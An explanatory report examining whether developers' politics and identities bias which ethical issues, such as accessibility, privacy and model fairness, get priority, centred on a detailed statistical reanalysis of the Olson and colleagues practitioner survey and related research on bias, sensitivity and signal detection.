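# Do Developers' Political Views and Personal Identities Bias Which Ethical Issues Get Priority in Product Development?

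## What does it mean for politics or identity to bias ethical priorities?

Software and AI products can harm people, for example by leaking personal data, shutting out disabled users or treating one group of customers worse than another. The people who build these products often know of more such problems than they have time to fix, so they choose, often informally, which to work on first. In the 2020s, researchers in software engineering and human-computer interaction began to ask whether developers' politics and identities affect those choices.

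Suppose a team at a bank is building an app for small loans, and it has time to fix only one of three known problems before the release in two weeks. Blind customers cannot finish an application because the screen reader, software that reads a display aloud, skips the submit button. The app uploads each customer's full contact list, which the loan decision does not need. The model that predicts whether an applicant will repay makes more mistakes about recent immigrants than about anyone else.

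This invented team has ordinary problems. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), practitioners described apps that nobody had properly tested with screen readers and employers who pushed for more user data than they disclosed. One of the 26 people interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) described a model that kept making mistakes about Black people in Ecuador, who did not match its American dataset.

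In this report, a practitioner is anyone paid to help build software or AI, including testers, data scientists and product managers as well as developers. An ethical issue is a practice, decision or product feature that could harm users or society. Prioritisation means deciding which ethical issues get attention, time and money first. This is narrower than caring about them, since everyone on the loan team may want all three problems fixed but disagree about which to fix first.

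### Where a team sets its priorities

Much of the ranking happens before the loan team meets to discuss its last two weeks, and some happens before a project exists. *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how companies choose among ideas for AI products, reports that practitioners rejected some ideas mainly because of their ethical risks. Once the bank has settled on a loan model, someone has to decide what the model will predict. The bank's database doesn't record "creditworthiness," so the data scientists choose a substitute, such as the probability of missing a payment. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, treat this choice as an ethical one in its own right, because the bank may have less accurate records of the chosen variable for some groups than for others. If its records of missed payments are less complete for recent immigrants, then months before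 any bug reports are filed, the team has already put those applicants at a disadvantage.

Ethical issues can then lose priority when requirements are set and the team meets to sort its list of pending tasks. A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness lost out unless someone had explicitly framed it as a product requirement, and 16 of the 26 interviewees described putting functional features ahead of it. Accessibility can lose out in the same way. *Practitioner Views on Mobile App Accessibility* (Indika, Kazman and Peruma, 2026) surveyed 110 app developers in 43 countries. Ten had built no accessibility features into mobile apps, and four of those ten said nobody had required any.

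Work on data and testing also shapes priorities, though less visibly, because a team can only rank the problems it has found. The loan team knows about the errors on recent immigrants because somebody thought to compare them with other applicants. Without that comparison, the team's list would have two items. The timing of tests matters too, because a fault found late costs more to repair and has to compete with everything else found late. When Indika and colleagues asked developers at what stage they test for accessibility, 31 named the testing phase, 28 the development phase, 18 the last stretch before release and only nine the start of the project.

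The launch decision is the last chance to change which ethical issues get priority. In the fairness study, one interviewee would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained, while another would rather move the deadline.

### Why the specification does not settle the order

Even a good specification would not remove the need for people to make these judgements. One difficulty is that requirements can be vague. Boufaied and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background", which leaves developers unsure what to measure. There are several measures of fairness, and they conflict. Under statistical parity, the bank approves the same share of applicants in every group. Under equalised odds, approval rates are the same across groups among applicants who would repay, and also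 among those who would not.

Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants in one group would repay their loans, and 60 of every 100 in another. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, so its approval rates would be 80% and 60%. It would satisfy equalised odds but fail statistical parity. To approve 70% of each group, the bank would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would not. When repayment rates differ, a model can meet both conditions only if its approvals are unrelated to who repays. Someone has to choose a measure, and that choice partly determines how serious the loan team's third problem looks.

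Precise requirements would not settle the team's priorities either. If the bank specified an accessibility standard, a limit on data collection and a fairness measure, the team would know for certain that it had three defects, but not which to fix first. Severity labels help less than they seem to, because whoever assigns them still has to make that judgement.

### Political views and identity

Political views are opinions about matters such as how far the state should regulate companies or what it should do about inequality. Identity is a person's race, gender, sexuality, disability, nationality, class and similar characteristics, and therefore their position in society. Argument can change a person's political views, but it can't change a characteristic such as blindness. A person's position in society also doesn't determine their opinions. Two blind testers, for example, may vote for opposing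 parties and disagree about whether a bank should hold its customers' contacts.

Surveys nevertheless often treat political views and identity together. Olson and colleagues asked employees about each in consecutive, almost identically worded questions. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, collected political views alongside gender, age, ethnicity and education to explore how far a person's social location influences which values they think important. Treating the two together makes some sense, because people bring both to work from outside it, and both matter to anyone who worries that the people building technology are not representative of the people using it.

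Politics and identity can relate differently to ethical priorities. Jakesch and colleagues found that liberal-leaning respondents were more likely than others to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, while people who reported having experienced discrimination were not. Leaning liberal and reporting discrimination were only weakly correlated (0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Combining politics and identity into a single "background" variable would have hidden this difference.

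### Four claims, four kinds of evidence

The statement "Developers' politics and identities bias ethical priorities" combines at least four claims, and a study that supports one may have no bearing on another.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People rank ethical issues differently | Rankings of the same list of issues by many people |
| The differences follow politics or identity | Those rankings together with each person's politics and identity, compared among people with similar jobs, seniority and countries |
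| The differences change the work or the product | Experiments or records that connect who did the work with what the team fixed, built or released |
| The change is a distortion | A defensible standard for which issue should have come first |

Suppose the tester on the loan team puts the screen reader first, the security engineer the contact list and the data scientist the model. Each has chosen the problem closest to their own job, and their politics and identities may have nothing to do with it. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) describe similar differences in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, for which they interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for fighting human trafficking. One, who works with dark-web intelligence, was ready to exploit personal data "regardless of any repercussions" where people were being exploited. Another, whose organisation built a support chatbot for possible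 victims, had designed it without user accounts and without collecting IP addresses, in case an abuser was looking over the user's shoulder. Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace such differences largely to professions and institutions. They did not choose interviewees by demographic characteristics, so identity may have played a part that their study could not detect.

Evidence on rankings is rather scarce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practice, only four of which explicitly compared how practitioners prioritise different concepts. Fairness and transparency ranked fairly high in two of the four and lower in the other two, which the reviewers attributed to differences in setting and sampling.

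A different team might have three data scientists with the same job and experience. One, a recent immigrant, ranks the problem with the model first. Another, who distrusts large institutions on political grounds, ranks the problem with the contact lists first. The third has no strong view. Here the ranking does follow identity and politics. But then the bank's lawyers warn that a regulator may fine the bank over the contact lists, and the product manager picks that problem without asking anyone, so a team with quite different politics would have released the same app.

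Do-Ngoc and Carmel mainly study this gap between holding a view and changing a product. They distinguish between noticing a concern, judging how much it matters, acting on it and getting it built into the system, and they found people who had stopped at each point. One interviewee, who worked with police and border agencies, objected to rules under which men could never count as highly vulnerable and developed an alternative model, but few people adopted it. Another person concluded that a tool for assessing forced-labour risk needed close work with its future users, but had no resources for this, and the prototype remained unfinished. Deng and colleagues, drawing on a much larger body of research, also report that practitioners may recognise a value in principle without giving it priority in their daily work.

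In a last version of the team, a blind tester argues for fixing the screen-reader fault first and wins. His identity has changed the release, but whether it has distorted it depends on facts about the three problems and on how one weighs them. Suppose the team can switch off the contact upload remotely a week after launch, and a human loan officer reviews every refusal and catches most of the model's mistakes, but blind customers cannot apply at all. Then the tester was right, and his sighted colleagues, who had ranked the fault third, were wrong. Different facts could reverse that judgment. Even people who agree on the facts may disagree about how to weigh shutting out a few customers completely against treating many somewhat worse.

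Olson and colleagues asked practitioners whether politics affects their coworkers' priorities. The answers fall outside the four kinds of evidence because they are opinions about whether such influence exists. They are still useful, since practitioners see decisions that outsiders do not, but they reflect those decisions only indirectly.

### The bias reading and the sensitivity reading

If politics and identity are interpreted as biases, they distort which ethical issues get priority. By this interpretation, the blind tester has given his own problem a higher priority to the detriment of other customers.

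On the sensitivity reading, a person's background helps them notice real ethical issues, or how background shapes priorities. For example, the blind tester caught a fault that his sighted colleagues had missed for months.

Both readings fit the same event, so choosing between them requires some account of what the team ought to have done, not just evidence of an influence. The bias reading is easy to find outside product teams too. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) draws on a survey of 280 software engineering researchers, one of whom complained of conferences "pushing a political (usually woke) agenda". The survey had no direct question about politics, and this single comment about conferences illustrates the attitude without showing how common it is among people who build products.

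The widespread belief that technology is neutral makes it more natural to see the influence of politics or identity on priorities as bias. According to this belief, a tool carries no values of its own, and any good or harm comes from how people use it. If that were right, building a product would be a purely technical job. Competent people would prioritize the work the same way whoever they were, and any trace of politics or identity in their priorities would look improper. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) observes that explicit arguments for the neutrality of machine learning rarely appear in print, but that related ideas are part of everyday conversation, such as the idea that social effects lie outside a researcher's expertise. One technology developer told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that ethics belongs to the "applicator" of a technology and not to its builder. Philosophers have long disputed neutrality,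 but a practitioner who takes it for granted may hear a question about colleagues' politics as a question about their misconduct, and answer accordingly.

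## What do practitioners say about their colleagues' politics and identities?

Most of the evidence on how practitioners see their colleagues' politics and identities comes from two multiple-choice questions in a survey by Olson and colleagues. The survey covered ethics at work more broadly, and 217 practitioners completed it in August 2024 and January 2025. Fewer than half of those who answered the two questions thought employees' political views affected how they prioritised ethical issues, and fewer than one in five thought identity did. How reliable these figures are depends on who answered and how they understood the questions.

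### How the survey worked

Earlier research on ethics in technology companies concentrated on AI, user-experience designers or people who already campaigned for ethics at work. Olson and three colleagues, from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Utrecht University, wanted to study a wider range of jobs and products. They published their results in the peer-reviewed proceedings of the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

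Thirteen members of the researchers' group and nine outside developers commented on drafts of the questionnaire. The researchers then piloted it with 150 people on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and revised the questions over four rounds of discussion.

Olson and colleagues also recruited these respondents on Prolific, paying an average of 11 euros an hour. On 13 August 2024 they required only experience in software, and approved 150 submissions. On 6 January 2025 they sought women, people of colour and people from the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and approved 68 more. The median respondent took about nine minutes in August and nearly 18 in January. Olson and colleagues do not explain the difference or say whether the 150 people in the pilot were the August respondents. If they were, some of the wording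 may have changed between August and January.

Payment can attract people who click at random or who have never worked in software, so the questionnaire included three attention checks. Respondents had to identify the programming language among Docker, Javascript, Scrum and GUI Design, and to recognise Git as a version control system, which is software that tracks changes to code. The other check told them to select "Accessibility". The researchers rejected 38 people who failed, one of whom had finished the survey in 19 seconds. The checks were probably better at catching careless respondents than people who falsely claimed experience, since a hobbyist who has never had a job in software could pass all three.

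Olson and colleagues showed respondents a list of 16 issues to make clear what they meant by ethical issues: accessibility, accountability, addiction, censorship, content theft, cyberbullying, discrimination, sustainability, harmful advertising, identity theft, inappropriate content, privacy, safety, scams, misinformation and transparency. Two members of the team had developed the list with another researcher from complaints in app reviews.

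The question about politics is complicated because it required one answer for all 16 issues on this list. Left and right argue about censorship, misinformation and discrimination, but almost everyone opposes identity theft, so a respondent might have believed that politics affected priorities on misinformation but not on scams.

About half of the respondents described ethical issues at their company in more detail, and the researchers sorted these comments into 164 entries. Privacy accounted for 42, accessibility for 19, accountability for 18, transparency for 14 and the environment for 10. Since the researchers described every issue with more than five entries, censorship, misinformation and discrimination must have had five or fewer each. The ethical issues these practitioners had in mind seem to have been mostly data collection, untested screen readers and managers who never answered for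 their mistakes. People of different politics may well disagree about those too, but they are further from the usual political arguments.

### The two questions and the answers

The politics question began "Do employees' political views affect how they prioritise ethical issues" and then specified software developed by the respondent's employer. The identity question replaced "political views" with "identities (e.g., race, ability, sexuality, gender, etc)". The examples did not include class or nationality, and some respondents may have taken "ability" to mean skill. Both questions measure how far respondents think politics or identity affects the priorities of employees in general.

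| Answer | Politics (181 people) | Identity (180 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely not | 53 (29.3%) | 77 (42.8%) |
| Might or might not | 41 (22.7%) | 28 (15.6%) |
| Definitely yes | 15 (8.3%) | 7 (3.9%) |
| Probably not or Probably yes (derived by subtraction) | 72 (39.8%) | 68 (37.8%) |

The paper's text gives counts for only three of the five answers, so the exact split on politics is unknown. If all 72 people in the bottom row had chosen "Probably yes", 87 of 181 (48%) would have been on the yes side, which is still short of a majority. If they had all chosen "Probably not", 69% would have been on the no side. These limits are calculated from the paper's counts, and the real split lies somewhere between them.

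The split on identity is easier to work out. Olson and colleagues state that 67% of respondents did not believe that identities influence priorities. If that figure combines "Definitely not" and "Probably not", then 43 or 44 people (about 24%) must have answered "Probably not" and 24 or 25 (13% or 14%) "Probably yes". Together with the seven who were certain, 17% or 18% were on the yes side. The "Probably" figures and the yes total are also derived.

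Respondents rejected the influence of identity more firmly than that of politics, answering "Definitely not" more often by over 13 points. The researchers did not test this difference, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, even if two separate groups of this size had answered the two questions.

We can only guess why people were readier to see an influence from politics than from identity. Political views are partly views about what counts as harm and who should prevent it, so a link with ethical priorities is easy to imagine. Saying that a colleague's race or sexuality affects their priorities can sound like stereotyping, so some respondents may have avoided answering "yes."

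Thirty-six of the 217 people gave no usable answer about politics, and 37 gave none about identity. The researchers had made most questions optional because many practitioners have signed non-disclosure agreements. An earlier question, about whether people's employers had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical, also had 181 answers, the same number as the politics question, so reluctance to discuss politics was probably not the main reason for the missing answers.

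### What a yes or a no can mean

Three people could all answer "Definitely yes" to the politics question yet disagree about which issues politics moves up or down the list and whether users gain from it. One might have a left-wing colleague who insists on testing every model for racial bias, another a libertarian colleague who objects whenever the product manager wants to store location data, and the third a boss who dismisses both kinds of request as activism. Their answers would count as identical, and they couldn't explain what they meant because the survey's only open question came earlier and concerned the ethical issues themselves.

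People could also have answered "no" for different reasons. Politics may make no difference at a company because everyone votes the same way, because nobody discusses it, because managers set the priorities, or because people with different politics still agree about which problems to fix. Some respondents may have thought there was nothing to prioritise. Olson and colleagues put the two questions to everyone, including the 88 people who had reported no ethical issues in their employer's software, and people who reported more issues tended to perceive more influence.

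"Might or might not" is even harder to interpret. Someone who has seen politics matter in one project but not in another could choose it, and so could someone who has no idea. Many respondents were poorly placed to know. A tester at a large bank may have a fair sense of the politics of the six people on her team, but not of the thousands of other employees. It is also unclear whether "employees" includes the tester herself.

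Olson and colleagues suggest that the 67% who saw no influence of identity may lack awareness of how demographic background shapes people's ethical perspectives. They worry that where most of a team thinks this way, colleagues from underrepresented groups may find their views undervalued. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the survey did not independently measure how anyone's colleagues set their priorities. A developer who answers "Definitely not" may be overlooking something, or may have watched her team sort its tasks for years and be right. Treating her answer as a lack of awareness assumes that identity did affect her team's priorities, which is what the question was meant to test.

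### Who answered

Software developers made up 37% of the sample, data scientists 14%, testers 12%, project managers 11% and consultants 8%. Participants worked for more than 100 companies, and the largest group, 38%, had two to five years' experience. About a third lived in Africa, a quarter in Western Europe and a sixth in North America.

The Olson survey's respondents were an unusual group for this field. Of these respondents, 38% were Black and 33% were white, and there were almost as many women as men. Deng and colleagues reviewed research on responsible AI in industry and found that about 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and that many of the studies that reported gender and race noted too many white, Western men. The Olson survey was ordinary in size, since the surveys in the review had 201 respondents on average.

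The sample's diversity comes mostly from two groups, however. Of the 217 respondents, 62 were white men from the Global North and 61 were Black women from the Global South, together 57% of the sample. Of the 83 Black respondents, 69 were women and 68 lived in the Global South. Of the 72 white respondents, 63 were men, seven were women, and 70 lived in the Global North.

Olson and colleagues measured this overlap with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two characteristics are unrelated and 1 when each can be predicted perfectly from the other. It was above 0.8 between race, nationality and country of residence. They reported a value in the same range for gender and residence, but their counts of men and women in the North and South imply about 0.6 (derived), which is still strong.

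Because gender and region overlap so much in this survey, a difference between men and women may really be a difference between Europe and South Africa, where 72 of the respondents came from. The researchers themselves point to regional differences to explain why marginalised respondents felt more able to act on ethical concerns, citing South African corporate governance and Ubuntu, a philosophy that roots a person's identity in responsibility to the community. The January round also deliberately sought out people of colour, women and people from the Global South, so anything that changed between August and January could look like a difference between demographic groups.

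### Differences by disability, class and country

Olson and colleagues report no significant difference by race or gender in answers to the two questions about politics and identity, although answers differed by both elsewhere in the survey. For instance, women were more likely than men, and Black respondents more likely than white respondents, to say that their company considered how new features might affect different demographic groups.

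Disability was the only characteristic that made a significant difference on both questions. Disabled respondents were more likely to think that politics (p < 0.05) and identity (p < 0.01) affect ethical priorities. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the groups did not really differ. The researchers suggest that disabled practitioners probably bring critical perspectives to ethics, especially on accessibility and discrimination, which fits the sensitivity reading.

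This result depends on very few people, though. The paper's description of the sample does not include the number of disabled respondents, but the test results allow a rough estimate. The test compares each disabled respondent with each non-disabled one and counts how often the person from one particular group gives the higher answer. With 20 disabled and 160 other respondents, there would be 3,200 pairs, and a count near 1,600 would mean no difference. The actual count for the politics question was 683.5, which in groups of that size would give a p-value far below 0.001, but the researchers report only that it was below 0.05. If nearly everyone who answered the politics question also answered the one about disability, fewer than 20 disabled people were in this comparison, and two or three different answers could have changed the result.

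Answers differed by class only on the question about politics, where middle-class respondents saw more political influence than upper-class respondents did (p < 0.05). The researchers don't explain this difference. Upper-class employees might, for example, hold more senior jobs or work in different kinds of company.

People in the Global North and the Global South also answered the politics question differently (p < 0.05), but Olson and colleagues do not say which group saw more influence. A follow-up test found a difference between the 24 women in the North and the 66 women in the South. The test statistic for Northern compared with Southern women is positive, so the Northern women had higher scores, but whether a high score means "yes" or "no" depends on how the researchers numbered the answers.

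The published results don't settle whether women in the North or the South saw more political influence. When the researchers asked whether ethics had come up during onboarding, Northern men had higher scores than Southern women. Women and Black respondents reported more such discussions, so a high score on that question seems to mean "no". If the politics question used the same numbering, women in the South saw more political influence. But the comparison of middle-class with upper-class respondents on the politics question also has a positive statistic, and the researchers say the middle class saw more influence. If they compared the two classes in that order, a high score means "yes", and women in the North saw more.

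Any of these four differences could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran many tests. They compared answers by about ten characteristics, including sexuality, neurodivergence and years of experience, which makes about 20 tests for two questions. If none of the characteristics mattered, one of the 20 tests would still be expected to give a p-value below 0.05. Four did: disability twice, and class and residence once each. That is more than chance would usually produce, but it doesn't show which of the four differences are real. The researchers corrected for multiple comparisons between pairs of groups within a question, but they describe no such correction across questions and characteristics. The same correction across all 20 tests would require a p-value below 0.0025. Class and residence would probably miss that threshold, and the result for disability and identity, which the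 paper gives only as below 0.01, might miss it too.

### Respondents' own politics

The survey's optional demographic questions included ones about sex, gender, nationality, race, disability, neurodivergence and socioeconomic status. The paper does not list political views among them and does not compare respondents by their politics. The survey therefore cannot show whether left-wing and right-wing practitioners see the same amount of political influence around them, or whether each side notices it mainly in the other.

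Kim and Jesiek (2023) found that engineers in computing, electronics and IT were less conservative than engineers in manufacturing, that women were more liberal than men, and that people in higher positions were more conservative. If the same is true inside software companies, respondents' answers about "employees" may depend on whom they picture. A junior developer might see no political differences when she thinks of her own team, but some when she thinks of the people who approve its budget.

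Other surveys have asked people about their politics and values, but not about which problems in a product they would prioritise. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that AI researchers' politics were related to whose interests they thought should count. Those further to the right were more in favour of protecting the welfare of businesses for its own sake, and this link was markedly stronger among researchers than among the public. They were also less in favour of protecting AI systems that might one day have experiences of their own.

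The *2019 Viewpoint Inclusion Survey Report* (2019) asked respondents whether their own ideological views affected their ability to do their work. At companies with a political agenda, about half said their views did, at least somewhat, compared with about one in ten at companies without one. But people who clash with their colleagues over politics may be quicker to conclude that their employer has an agenda. Being unable to work well because of one's views is also different from ranking a privacy fault above an accessibility fault because of them.

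No later survey appears to have repeated Olson and colleagues' two questions. Deng and colleagues count the Olson survey among the four studies in their review that compared practitioners' priorities, but its respondents ticked which of the 16 issues they thought were present in their employer's software rather than ranking them.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a survey of computer science students in Canada and the United States, used a design that would avoid some of these problems. For each of several ethical issues, students stated how concerned they were and chose the statement that best described the views of most computer science graduates looking for work. They could explain their choices in a text box. The survey was about job-hunting and did not cover politics or identity, but the same format would let practitioners say which issues they think their colleagues' politics affects,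 and in which direction.

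## Why do people who see political influence also report more ethical issues?

Practitioners in the Olson survey who thought employees' politics affected ethical priorities also tended to report more ethical issues in their employer's software. The same was true of those who thought identity had an influence. Olson and colleagues mention two possible explanations, that politics makes products worse or that people who notice politics are better at noticing ethical problems. Their data fit either one, along with several explanations that have little to do with politics.

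### How strong the link is

Olson and colleagues asked respondents to describe the presence of ethical issues in their employer's software on a short scale. Of the 217 respondents, 88 chose the lowest option, "No ethical issues", 18 chose the highest, "Several ethical issues", 105 answered somewhere in between, and six did not know. Someone who "reported more issues" therefore chose a higher step on this scale, which is a rougher measure than a count.

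The researchers compared these answers with perceived influence using Spearman's rank correlation, or rho. It measures how closely two rankings of the respondents match, one by the issues they reported and the other by the influence they perceived. Rho is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It was 0.409 for politics and 0.306 for identity (p < 0.001 for both).

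These correlations leave room for many exceptions. If the two answers were unrelated, 50 of every 100 people in the half of respondents who reported more ethical issues would also be in the half who saw more political influence. With a rho of 0.409, that number is about 64. For the influence of personal identity, where rho is 0.306, it is about 60. Both figures are calculated from the correlations, assuming that the attitudes behind the answers follow a bell curve.

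Chance is an unlikely explanation for these links. Both would remain significant after a strict correction for 20 tests, while the results on class and residence probably would not. The strength of the links is less certain. The 95% confidence intervals (derived) run from about 0.28 to 0.53 for politics and from 0.16 to 0.44 for identity. They overlap a good deal, so the link with politics may not be the stronger one.

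Differences between participants from the Global North and South were too small to explain the correlations. The sample was mostly white men from the North and Black women from the South. If one group had given higher answers to both questions, a correlation would appear even if the two answers were unrelated within each group. But judging by the reported p-values, region had a correlation of at most about 0.24 with reported issues and 0.20 with perceived political influence. Multiplying those figures shows that region could account for only about 0.05 of the 0.409 (derived). The paper gives no separate correlations for the two groups, though, so the link could be strong in one and absent in the other.

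### Bias, sensitivity and the "myth of neutrality"

Olson and colleagues' first explanation is that respondents see politics and identity as harmful to ethical work. This matches the bias reading. For example, a manager who regards accessibility as a left-wing cause might keep moving a screen-reader fault down the priority list. The fault would stay in the product, and her colleagues would report both an ethical issue and a political influence.

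Their second explanation matches the sensitivity reading. People who recognise that background shapes priorities may be more sensitive to ethics in general, so they notice more issues. If so, the manager's politics may have done no damage. The correlation would come from differences between respondents, because some notice both the ethical issues and the politics while others at the same company notice neither.

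The researchers seem to prefer the second explanation. They link the idea that ethical work should be neutral to the belief that technology is neutral. They call this belief a "myth of neutrality", a phrase from a 1984 conference paper by Mowshowitz. Olson and colleagues argue that assuming neutrality encourages companies to react to social harms late and uncritically.

However, believing that technology is neutral is different from believing that people should set their politics aside when they rank its problems. Someone can think judges ought to ignore their politics while knowing that many don't. Respondents who thought technology was neutral would probably report few ethical issues and little political influence, which would help to produce the correlation, but those who only wanted colleagues to be impartial might see plenty of both and object to the influence. Olson and colleagues did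 not ask about neutrality, so their data cannot show how common either belief was.

The lack of a significant gender difference in perceived influence is only weak evidence against the sensitivity explanation. Women reported more issues than men, so if a general alertness lay behind both answers, they might also be expected to perceive more influence. But the gender difference in reported issues was modest, and given the correlation of 0.409 between the two measures, the expected difference in perceived influence would be less than half as large. A survey of about 180 people would usually miss a difference that small (derived).

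### Explanations that need neither

A troubled workplace could lead people both to see political influence and to report more ethical issues. When a company has no clear rules about privacy or accessibility, more faults reach users, and whoever cares most or argues longest decides which to fix, so personal views can have more influence. The survey results show some signs of such trouble. Of 181 respondents, 68 said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Respondents whose companies put investors' expectations first also reported more issues than those whose companies put quality first. The second result is shaky because the investor-first group had only 25 people and the paper prints the same test statistics for a different comparison, of how much each priority interfered with ethics. One of the two may be a copying error.

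Open disputes could also lead people to report both political influence and more ethical issues, even at a company whose products are no worse than other companies'. If 40 employees sign a letter against a contract with a border agency, everybody at the company learns that the contract raises an ethical issue and that colleagues disagree about it politically. At a company with the same contract but no open dispute, a tester might never hear about the issue or the disagreement.

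The questions themselves may also explain the correlation. The 88 people who reported no ethical issues had nothing to prioritise. If many of them therefore chose "Definitely not" for politics and identity, their answers would create a correlation even if they knew nothing about their colleagues. The paper does not give rho for only the 123 people who did report issues, which would show how much of the correlation remains.

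The respondents' mood could matter too. A developer who has just missed a promotion may describe both the product and her colleagues unkindly. Organisational psychologists call this common method bias: two answers are related partly because they come from the same person or the same method of measurement. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes besides mood, including a wish to appear consistent and "implicit theories", which are people's existing beliefs about which things occur together. Someone who assumes that office politics leads to bad products may report faults and then infer that politics was involved.

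To see how much this matters, Podsakoff and colleagues collected 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses, most of them about subjects such as leadership and job satisfaction. When one person rated both variables, the correlations were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large as when different people rated them. If the lowest of those ratios applied to the Olson survey, the correlations would fall to about 0.25 for politics and 0.19 for identity (derived). These estimates are rough because two colleagues see different parts of a company, so using separate respondents can also weaken a real relationship.

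Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Spector (2006), in *Method Variance in Organizational Research*, calls the belief that shared methods automatically inflate correlations an urban legend. *Common Method Variance in IS Research*, which covers information systems, a field closer to software development, reports that the bias was present but not substantial in a survey of 227 people. The Olson correlations are likely somewhat inflated, but it would be wrong to dismiss them just because they come from a single questionnaire.

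Finally, some people say yes to almost any survey question. This habit probably matters less here, because the question about issues used a severity scale rather than a yes-or-no choice. It is also fairly easy to check, because people who habitually agree should also say yes to favourable questions, such as whether the company discussed ethics when they joined, while discontented people should say no to those questions but still report political influence.

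### Better detection or a lower threshold

Even if the correlation reflects differences between people, "greater ethical sensitivity" could mean that some people are better at telling real problems from harmless features, or that they need less evidence before complaining. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two possibilities.

The theory assumes that a reviewer forms an impression of how worrying each feature is and flags those above some threshold. Two rates describe the result. The hit rate, H, is the share of features with real problems that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound features that the reviewer flags by mistake. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that turn these rates into a measure of detection, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a measure of the threshold, c:

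d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell problems from sound features, and higher values mean better detection. The reviewer is reluctant to flag features when c is positive and flags them readily when c is negative.

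A hypothetical banking app has 100 features, 20 of which have real ethical problems. Three reviewers examine all 100. Reviewer A catches 60% of the problems and wrongly flags 10% of the sound features, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5.

| Reviewer | Real problems flagged (of 20) | Sound features flagged (of 80) | Total flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (60%) | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
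| B | 18 (90%) | 12 (15%) | 30 | 2.3 | −0.12 |
| C | about 15 (74%) | about 15 (19%) | 30 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

B and C each flag ten more features than A. Six of B's extra ten are real problems, but only about three of C's are. C is no better than A at telling features with real problems from those without, and has only lowered the threshold for flagging them. B and C each reported 30 issues, so their totals alone don't show which of them to trust.

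B's threshold is also lower than A's. If B kept the same d′ but used A's threshold, B would flag about 15 real problems and four sound features, or 19 in all, one fewer than A (derived). Since most features in the app are sound, much of the benefit of better detection is fewer false alarms. This is a problem for the sensitivity explanation, because a more perceptive practitioner will not necessarily report more issues, and may do so only because she is also readier to call something an issue.

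The number of issues a person reports also depends on the product. If A moved to a company where 40 of 100 features had real problems and judged features the same way as before, A would flag 30 features, 24 with real problems and six without. Respondents to the Olson survey worked for more than 100 companies and each described their own employer's software, so the survey cannot distinguish A at a worse company from B or C.

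Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the impressions left by problems and by features without problems both follow bell curves with the same spread. Researchers can test this if reviewers rate how sure they are, but not if reviewers only give yes-or-no flags. The method also needs an answer key. It is fairly easy to establish whether a screen reader skips a button, but much harder to establish whether a reminder to open the app every evening is harmful, and people's politics may affect the answer key on such questions.

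### What happens when researchers measure false alarms

An experiment on sexism shows why false alarms are worth measuring. In *Learning to detect sexism*, König and Heine (2023) randomly assigned 73 adults to watch a video about subtle sexism, overt sexism or conspiracy theories. Everyone then rated short statements, six that experts considered sexist and six that they did not. The subtle-sexism group called 88% of the sexist statements sexist, compared with 66% in the conspiracy-theory group. But the subtle-sexism group also called 40% of the non-sexist statements sexist, compared with 30% in the conspiracy-theory group.

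Participants also gave graded ratings, so König and Heine could estimate how often someone would rate a sexist statement above a harmless one. This was 80% after the video on subtle sexism and 76% after the one on conspiracy theories, not a significant difference. They concluded that the training had made people claim sexism more often without making them more accurate, the same pattern as Reviewer C's. But each group had only about 25 people, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 7 points worse to 15 points better, so the study could not rule out a real improvement.

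Research on ethics training for technologists doesn't always allow this check. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) tested group discussions of design decisions between people and AI agents. It measured "ethical sensitivity" as awareness of ethical issues and reasoning about them, and both rose by well over one standard deviation. Neither measure counts false alarms, so participants may have become better at recognising problems, quicker to suspect them, or both.

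Other researchers have used the same approach to test whether group differences in perceiving racism come from better knowledge. Nelson, Adams and Salter gave 199 white and 74 Black American students a history test that mixed documented racist incidents with plausible invented ones. The Association for Psychological Science reported in *Claims of "Post-Racial" Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance* that the Black students recognised more of the true incidents but did not accept more of the false ones. They resembled Reviewer B more than Reviewer C, and their knowledge partly explained why they perceived more present-day racism than the white students did.

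The evidence for this finding is mixed. *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2018) presented further support, but *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser and colleagues, 2018) reported two replications at a different institution in which the gap in knowledge was much smaller and not significant. Politics may matter in a similar way. Two preregistered studies with 463 participants, published as *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022), found that white Republicans knew less about historical racism than white Democrats and perceived less racism in the present. None of these studies involved software, and knowing history is different from spotting a fault in an app. But a similar test for practitioners would be simple to build by mixing real faults with features that only look suspicious.

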